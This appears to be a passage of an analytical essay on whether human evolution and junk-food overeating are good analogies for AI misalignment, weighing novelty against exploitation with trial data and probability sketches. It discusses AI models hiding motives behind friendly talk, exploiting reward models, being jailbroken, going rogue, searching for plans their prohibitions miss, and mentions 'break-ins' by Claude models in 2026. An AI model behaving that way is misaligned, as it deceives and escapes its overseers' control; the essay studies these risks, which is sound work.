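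Yudkowsky and Soares respond to such evidence that an AI's friendly talk proves little when training has rewarded it for talking that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. They argue that a hidden motive is always possible, but that it is unreasonable to believe in one without specific evidence. Carlsmith similarly objects that if pessimists learn something from an AI's bad behaviour in new situations, they should also learn something from its good behaviour there.

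This objection to the novelty reading is strongest against the sharp left turn, since Soares concedes that his view leaves little for sceptics to observe before it is too late. It is much weaker against the claim that proxies are fragile, because researchers can test that claim by searching for inputs that break a system, as they have done with Go programs and reward models. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 have also made the models' record in new situations less clean than when Barnett and colleagues wrote, though the break-ins are not evidence of a hidden plan.

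Barnett and colleagues also argue that training controls a mind much more closely than evolution does. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI during training, can change every weight in the network, while natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Barnett and colleagues compare training to upbringing instead, because someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. One reader replied that developers adjust the weights only through a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard way of updating, both of which would fit easily into a genome.

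If Barnett and colleagues are right, closer control is a good way to deal with novelty, because it leaves less room for accidental proxies. It does not help with exploitation, because an optimizer that can adjust every weight is better at finding errors in the reward model than one that can only choose between genomes.

### Optimists and strong search

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's odd responses to jailbreaks as a guide to how it might behave when it is smarter and in different surroundings. Barnett and colleagues answer this argument from exploitation separately, saying they see no reason to expect that anyone will choose a superintelligent AI's inputs to make it fail.

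An optimist who blames candy sellers for human overeating, and thinks humans fail mainly when somebody exploits them, needs to show that nobody will exploit AI or that AI can withstand the attempt. Attackers already choose inputs for today's models, and nothing obvious would stop them from trying with later ones. Evidence that AI can withstand them is mixed. Some language models have become much harder to jailbreak, but Go programs with added defenses kept losing to new attacks. An AI can also find the flaws in its own motives while planning, with no outsider involved.

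Carlsmith tries to reduce how much resistance an AI needs. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would have a strong case against an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could, because even small errors in those goals might be disastrous. He argues that developers should instead build AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. Its motives could be quite strange, as long as it refused to go rogue on the inputs it actually met. It would not have to resist every input a clever attacker could construct.

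Carlsmith acknowledges that this leaves two worries. The AI has to refuse in new situations, including the first one in which failure would be catastrophic. An AI with even some long-term goals might also look for the nearest plan that its prohibitions do not cover. His argument is therefore strongest if human drives failed mainly because other people exploited them, and weaker if they failed because situations were new or because people searched for what they wanted.

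### Adversarial examples in *The Standard Analogy*

Davis's dialogue shows how easily a discussion can move between these readings. The pessimist, Doomimir, starts with novelty. He argues that modern parents have more ways to help their children that do nothing to spread their genes, and that if people could move their minds into computers, helping their children would no longer spread their genes at all. He also thinks that as a mind becomes better at optimizing, whatever it does not explicitly value will disappear, which is a claim about self-directed search.

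The optimist, Simplicia, answers that evolution gave very little guidance, since selection depended only on which genes spread, while developers can give an AI billions of examples of the outputs they want. She also thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that later humans would care about sex, sugar and fun.

Simplicia brings up adversarial examples, which fool image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs. She compares such a classifier to the AI that Doomimir fears, which seems well aligned in training while pursuing other goals. She finds two kinds of research encouraging. After adversarial training, the images that still fool a classifier tend to affect human perception too, and classifiers based on image-generating models handle unfamiliar images in a more human way.

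Neither character asks where a powerful AI's misleading inputs would come from. If an attacker constructed them, adversarial training would be the relevant research. If the AI met something new, research on how image classifiers perform on unfamiliar images would be a better guide. If the AI found the inputs through its own planning, both kinds of research would be only indirect evidence, because an image classifier does not choose what it looks at. Simplicia uses an exploitation failure to illustrate a fear about novelty, and Doomimir does not object.

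He argues instead that progress of this kind is far too small. Suppose a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, where each bit is like the answer to one yes-or-no question. A goal picked at random would have a one in $2^{100}$ chance of getting them all right, about one in $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Research that secured five of the bits would make the chance 32 times higher, about one in $4 \times 10^{28}$. Simplicia doubts that the target is so narrow. She says that if someone could reconstruct a plausible approximation of a lost work by Shakespeare, it might not matter much that some of it was wrong.

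Doomimir's figure is less daunting than it looks, because training does not pick goals at random. A single human comparison between two responses can supply up to one bit, so a thousand comparisons could in principle supply ten times as many bits as he asks for. But the comparisons have to cover the right differences, and developers can ask only about those they have thought of, such as the one between the coin and the wall in CoinRun. A difference they missed may never matter if the AI is merely in a new situation, but an attacker, or an AI searching on its own behalf, is much more likely to find it.

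## Whether evidence for one reading weakens the analogy

If researchers proved that food companies cause most human overeating, the evolution argument would lose a favourite example of a drive that failed because conditions were new. But losing that example would not show that human drives cope well with new conditions, as a short calculation demonstrates.

### When either cause is enough

For a given evolved drive, let $N$ mean that the drive is so fragile that new conditions alone would make it fail, and let $E$ mean that someone is exploiting it well enough to make it fail. Suppose that either is enough to make the drive fail, that they are independent, and that each has a probability of 0.5 before we know anything about the drive. The probabilities are only illustrative.

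There are four equally likely combinations of $N$ and $E$. The drive fails in three of them, and $N$ is true in two of those three, so seeing a failure $F$ raises the probability of $N$:

$$P(N \mid F) = \frac{1/2}{3/4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If we then learn that there was an exploiter, only the two combinations with $E$ remain. $N$ is true in one of them, so its probability returns to 0.5. If we learn instead that there was no exploiter, new conditions must have caused the failure.

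| What we know about the drive | Probability that it is fragile ($N$) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| It failed | 0.67 |
| It failed, and an exploiter was at work | 0.50 |
| It failed, and there was no exploiter | 1.00 |
| It kept working in new conditions | 0.00 |

Statisticians call this "explaining away". A wet lawn is evidence that it rained overnight, but much weaker evidence once someone finds that the sprinkler was on. The sprinkler isn't evidence of a dry night, though. Similarly, finding an exploiter removes the support that a failure gave to $N$ but isn't evidence against $N$.

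Evidence against $N$ has to come from drives that kept working in new conditions. The clearest cases are ones where no outsider was influencing the drive, because outsiders can support a drive as well as undermine it. If parents in a new kind of city have many children because the government pays them to, we learn little about how well their drives would have worked without the payments.

The calculation also assumes that exploiters choose their targets without regard to fragility, which is doubtful. A company that wants to profit from a desire will probably choose one that is easy to trigger. If exploiters target 80% of fragile drives and only 20% of sturdy ones, a failure raises the probability of $N$ from 0.5 to 0.83. Finding an exploiter then lowers it only to 0.80, so it does little to show that the drive was sturdy.

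### What people eat when researchers control the menu

Food is the example with the best experimental evidence. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) studied 20 adults living in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, made mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked.

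People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. Ultra-processed food is both new and engineered, so this result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Price and convenience can't explain the result, because the meals were free and participants could not choose the menu. The engineering still could, because the recipes had been developed through years of commercial testing.

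Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against the simplest story about exploitation, that they overate because the engineered food tasted much better. They ate the engineered food faster, and excluding drinks, it contained about 85% more calories per gram. A company that refines its products by watching sales could still arrive at food like this, since products that people eat quickly sell more.

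Kevin Hall, who led the trial, then ran a second one to find out which features of the food mattered. It compared four diets, each for a week. One feature was the number of calories per gram. The other was the share of "hyper-palatable" foods, which exceed set thresholds for fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, gave interim results for 18 of the planned 36 participants:

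| Diet | Calories per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyper-palatable foods | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | (baseline) |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 |
| Ultra-processed, dense but less hyper-palatable | 1.90 | 56% | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 |

Reducing the hyper-palatable foods cut intake by about 200 calories a day, and reducing energy density cut it by a further 630. The remaining difference of 170 calories could be due to chance, and so could the 200-calorie cut, though less plausibly. The trial has since finished, and Hall says in IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research* that the full results also show that lowering both features prevented overeating, even though about 80% of the calories still came from ultra-processed foods.

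Hall also explains in that interview that the food is so dense because manufacturers take water out of it to make it keep longer and stop bacteria growing. If preservation is the main reason, the density resembles the street lamp that traps moths, because companies introduced it for a purpose unrelated to appetite. On the interim figures, novelty in this sense would account for more of the overeating than the combinations of fat, sugar and salt that people usually mean when they call food engineered.

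There are two reasons to be cautious about that. First, companies may have started drying food to preserve it and then kept the densest products because people bought more of them. Second, the trial had no diet that was low in density but high in hyper-palatable foods, and the two features may strengthen each other. If they do, removing them in the opposite order would have divided the 830 calories differently.

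Texture also affects how much people eat. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets matched for how much people liked them and for calories per gram. Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the diet whose textures made them eat more slowly, and the difference lasted for the full two weeks. Softness could be a by-product of industrial processing or something manufacturers sought. Texture can't be the whole explanation, because people in Hall's second trial ate all four diets at about the same speed.

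Other trials show that engineered food does not always lead to overeating. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, reviews four that compared ultra-processed with minimally processed diets, including the 2019 trial:

- In a Japanese trial, nine men ate about 814 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. It also gave them about 15 g less fibre a day, which may explain the difference.
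- In the UPDATE trial, 55 people spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed healthy-eating guidelines. They lost weight on both, 2.06% on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Nobody dropped out during the ultra-processed periods, while 18% did during the others.
- In a Copenhagen trial of 43 men, *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* notes that calorie intake did not differ significantly between the diets.

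Louie objects that the diets in these trials differed in so many ways that none of the trials isolates processing as a cause. The trials also don't separate the effect of design from the effect of newness. To do that, researchers would need to compare two foods that are equally unlike ancestral foods, only one of which a company had designed to make people eat more.

### A drive that partly works

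The 2019 trial also contains some evidence that human appetite guides food choice better than is usually assumed. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalyzed the data to see which parts of each meal people chose. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but fewer calories, because they took large helpings of fruit and vegetables and left some of the pasta, steak and cream. The denser foods they left might well have contained enough calories to close the gap in calorie intake between the diets.

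Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals. In unprocessed meals, these come largely from foods with few calories, so a person who looks for them fills up before overeating. In ultra-processed meals, they come in high-calorie foods, partly because manufacturers add vitamins to foods such as breakfast cereal. The richest source of vitamin A in the unprocessed meals was carrots and spinach, and in the ultra-processed meals it was French toast sticks and pancakes. If they are right, an appetite for nutrients that once limited how much people ate no longer does. Part of the cause would be fortification, which began as a way to prevent deficiencies, so that part would be a novelty failure.

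The explanation is still a hypothesis that researchers fitted to old data, and people may just like blueberries (they ate 99% of them, but only 25% of the side salad). It suggests that the LessWrong Wiki's joke about lettuce and cheeseburgers is a little unfair to human taste. But it wouldn't lower $N$, because the appetite seemed to work better on food that resembles what people ate in the past than on food that doesn't.

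### Foods that tobacco companies owned

In the 1980s, American tobacco companies bought several of the country's largest food companies. This allows a comparison closer to the one the feeding trials lack. Tobacco-owned companies and their rivals sold foods in the same country at the same time, and all of these foods were new by evolutionary standards. If the tobacco-owned companies' foods were more tempting, ownership explains the difference better than novelty does.

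In *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023) compared 105 tobacco-owned foods with 587 others from 1988 to 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to be hyper-palatable through fat and salt, and 80% more likely through carbohydrate and salt. The researchers also measured combinations of fat and sugar, but their summary reports no such difference for those. Ice cream and candy bars, which supply most of the examples in the debate about AI, combine fat and sugar.

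The gap between tobacco-owned brands and their rivals understates the overall effect of tuning, because the rivals were tuning their products too. But tobacco companies chose which businesses to buy and may have preferred brands that were already fatty and salty, in which case the gap overstates the effect of their ownership. The study measured recipes rather than how much people ate. In the University of Kansas' *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*, lead researcher Tera Fazzino says the data cannot show what the companies intended.

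By 2018, after the tobacco companies had sold their food businesses, hyper-palatable foods were common both among brands they had once owned and among other brands. More than 57% of foods met the threshold for fat and salt. Rivals may have copied the recipes that sold best, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about competition between sellers.

Internal documents give better evidence of intent. *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food* (Schmidt, 2026) uses company papers disclosed in lawsuits to trace how Philip Morris developed Lunchables, a packaged lunch for children. Philip Morris bought food companies partly to share its cigarette research with them. *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026) reports that when designers could not make the artificial fats in Low-Fat Lunchables taste good, they turned to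 the company's experts on nicotine and flavour, who recorded consumers' brain waves during taste tests.

This is a clear case of searching for triggers. It also shows how an exploiter responds to resistance, since the low-fat version was meant to keep customers who had begun to worry about childhood obesity. But Lunchables are one brand, and we can't tell from the documents how much more children ate because of the research. The company also found that children liked having control over their lunch and being allowed to play with it, so some of the appeal had little to do with taste.

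In NPR's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods*, a trade association responded to the new research by stressing that its members' products are safe and affordable, but didn't address whether companies designed them to be hard to stop eating. A court may have to consider that question. Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, describes a lawsuit that San Francisco's City Attorney filed in December 2025, accusing several companies of intending to hack "human biological instincts". Ludwig, who studies obesity, thinks researchers should focus on what the food does to metabolism instead of how tasty it is. If Ludwig is right, the companies' search for better flavours may matter less than they or their critics think.

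These studies make it very likely that exploiters targeted the human appetite for fat and salt. In the simple model, that would bring $N$ back to 0.5 for this drive. But the second feeding trial separately supports $N$, because so much of the overeating was associated with a feature that did not originate as a way to exploit appetite. Critics of the evolution argument can fairly say that junk food is a poor example of pure novelty, but they can't use it to show that appetite would have been fine without the companies.

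### Which drives get mentioned

People who make the evolution argument naturally cite drives that failed, which makes their examples much weaker evidence about drives in general. Suppose humans have 20 evolved drives. On the fragile theory, each drive has an 80% chance of failing in new conditions when nothing is exploiting it, compared with 20% on the sturdy theory.

If someone picked three drives at random and all three had failed, that result would be 64 times as likely under the fragile theory as under the sturdy one ($0.8^3$ against $0.2^3$). Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should then be 98% confident in the fragile one. But suppose the person instead searched all 20 drives for three failures to write about. They would almost certainly find three if the fragile theory were true, and about 79% of the time if the sturdy theory were true. Their three examples should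 raise confidence in the fragile theory only from 50% to about 56%.

Doing better would require listing human drives before checking how each has fared, but no such list is generally accepted. Several drives seem, at first glance, to work well in modern environments. Thirst still gets people to drink when they need water, even though the water now comes from a tap. Most parents in modern cities still feed and protect their children, and people still make friends and help them through hard times.

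These drives are harder to judge by the standard the argument applies to contraception, which is the spread of genes. Friendship survives in modern cities, but nobody knows whether it still raises fitness, as it presumably did when friends shared food and fought off attackers. Parental care still keeps children alive, but parents who devote a great deal to one child may leave fewer descendants than they could have. An optimist who counts such drives as successes because people still behave in the old way should count sexual desire as a success too.

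The urge to breathe shows why a simple count could mislead even if everyone agreed on the standard. The feeling of suffocation comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, a proxy for running out of oxygen. The proxy works in houses, offices and cars, none of which existed when it evolved. But in a tank full of nitrogen, a worker still breathes out carbon dioxide, so he feels no need for air and can pass out and die without warning. Nobody is exploiting the drive in this case, and it is among the most reliable that humans have, but it still fails fatally in ways that only certain new conditions expose.

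One good example, such as the nitrogen tank, is therefore enough to show that proxies *can* fail when conditions are new. Showing that they *usually* fail would take a fair sample, which the evolution argument has never had. The weaker claim may be enough to worry a developer. If an AI's good behaviour depended on ten separate motives, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in some new situation, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 65%. Whether one failure would be a disaster depends on which motive failed and whether the others would limit the damage. Pessimists who expect an AI to lose almost everything its developers wanted need to show something much closer to the claim that proxies usually fail.

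### Whether findings about humans carry over to AI

This evidence about humans matters for AI only if the analogy holds. Philosophers usually judge an argument from analogy by asking about causes. Paul Bartha, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s article on the subject, has two main requirements. The argument should identify what connected the known features to the outcome in the familiar case, and no important difference should prevent the same connection in the new case. For example, a drug that cures mice is promising for humans if it acts on an enzyme that both species have. A difference in the shape of the human enzyme would matter a great deal to this argument, while the fact that mice have tails would not.

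Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy fails a test of this kind because the sudden growth of human abilities had a particular cause. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but culture let people pass on what they had learned, so human abilities could grow without waiting for genetic change. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small change to the genome. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

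AI developers instead put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it has learned, so Pope thinks there is no comparable store of wasted learning for an AI to unlock. Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities jumped, and if that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, and from which other carmakers can learn only to avoid doing the same.

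Pope doesn't rule out fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. But Pope thinks we should study those processes directly, and expects them to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to experiment on.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope's standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because we can nearly always find some specific cause of a past event that is missing from the present. He also imagined a different history, in which human abilities grew slowly over millions of years and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He argued that almost everyone would have found that history reassuring about AI, and that if it would have been evidence for optimism, the actual history must be at least some evidence for pessimism.

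Pope and Mowshowitz are each right under different assumptions. If we knew for certain that Pope had found the whole cause and that AI development lacks it, we could learn nothing more from the human record about how suddenly AI's abilities will grow. Mowshowitz's point applies if we are less than certain. As an invented example, suppose someone gives Pope's account an 80% chance of being right, and puts the chance of a sharp left turn at 10% if it is right and 40% if it is wrong. Their overall estimate should be 16%, which is higher than Pope's reasoning alone would support but far below what someone who had never heard Pope's objection would estimate from the analogy.

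Another critic of the essay doubts that animals ever lacked ways to pass on what they learn. Many species teach their young or learn by imitation, and in parts of a monkey's brain about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. The critic concludes that something else, still unknown, must explain why culture began to grow rapidly in humans. A reader answered that imitation is far weaker than speech because it copies an action without the reason for it, so Pope's argument might need only a small correction.

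Mowshowitz also thinks that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble people teaching other people, the process that Pope says caused the human jump. The two therefore disagree about how broadly to describe the cause. It is absent from AI if described narrowly, as a way around the loss of learning at death, but may be present if described more broadly, as a mind improving the process that produces its successors.

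Pope's account of culture explains why human *abilities* grew quickly. The arguments about contraception and junk food concern *motives*, and Pope makes a separate claim about those. He says that evolution shaped the brain's reward system, which contains no reference to fitness, and that each person then learned without supervision, whereas developers can reward the behaviour they want and step in when something goes wrong. This difference is real, but it isn't enough to prevent proxies. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for the coin and still learned a proxy.

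Applying Bartha's test to one cause at a time gives a mixed result:

| Cause in the human case | Is it present in AI development? |
|---|---|
| Selection favoured motives that merely went along with fitness | Yes, at least sometimes, as in CoinRun |
| Sellers search for whatever triggers a drive | Yes, when training exploits a reward model or attackers exploit a released one |
| Selection needs many generations to correct a drive | Mostly no, since developers can retrain a model within weeks |
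| Nobody was supervising | Partly, since developers supervise training but may not notice a fault |
| Learning began to build up across generations | Disputed |

A finding about humans applies to AI only to the extent that its cause is also present in AI. The evidence that companies tuned their food to human taste is a reasonable guide to what happens when training runs for a long time against a fixed reward model, since both involve a search for whatever scores well on a standard whose errors aren't being corrected. It is very weak evidence about an AI that encounters new options when nobody is searching for its weaknesses. Conversely, evidence that most human drives are robust would be only mildly reassuring about AI, because those drives had already persisted through ice ages, migrations and famines before modern conditions arose, and an AI's motives may not have been tested in any similar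 way.

AI researchers can also avoid the problem of selected examples by fixing a set of tests in advance and reporting all the results. OpenAI's study of training for traits like honesty, for example, reported both declines and improvements across all 53 of its tests. Nobody can give a comparable total number of cases for human drives.
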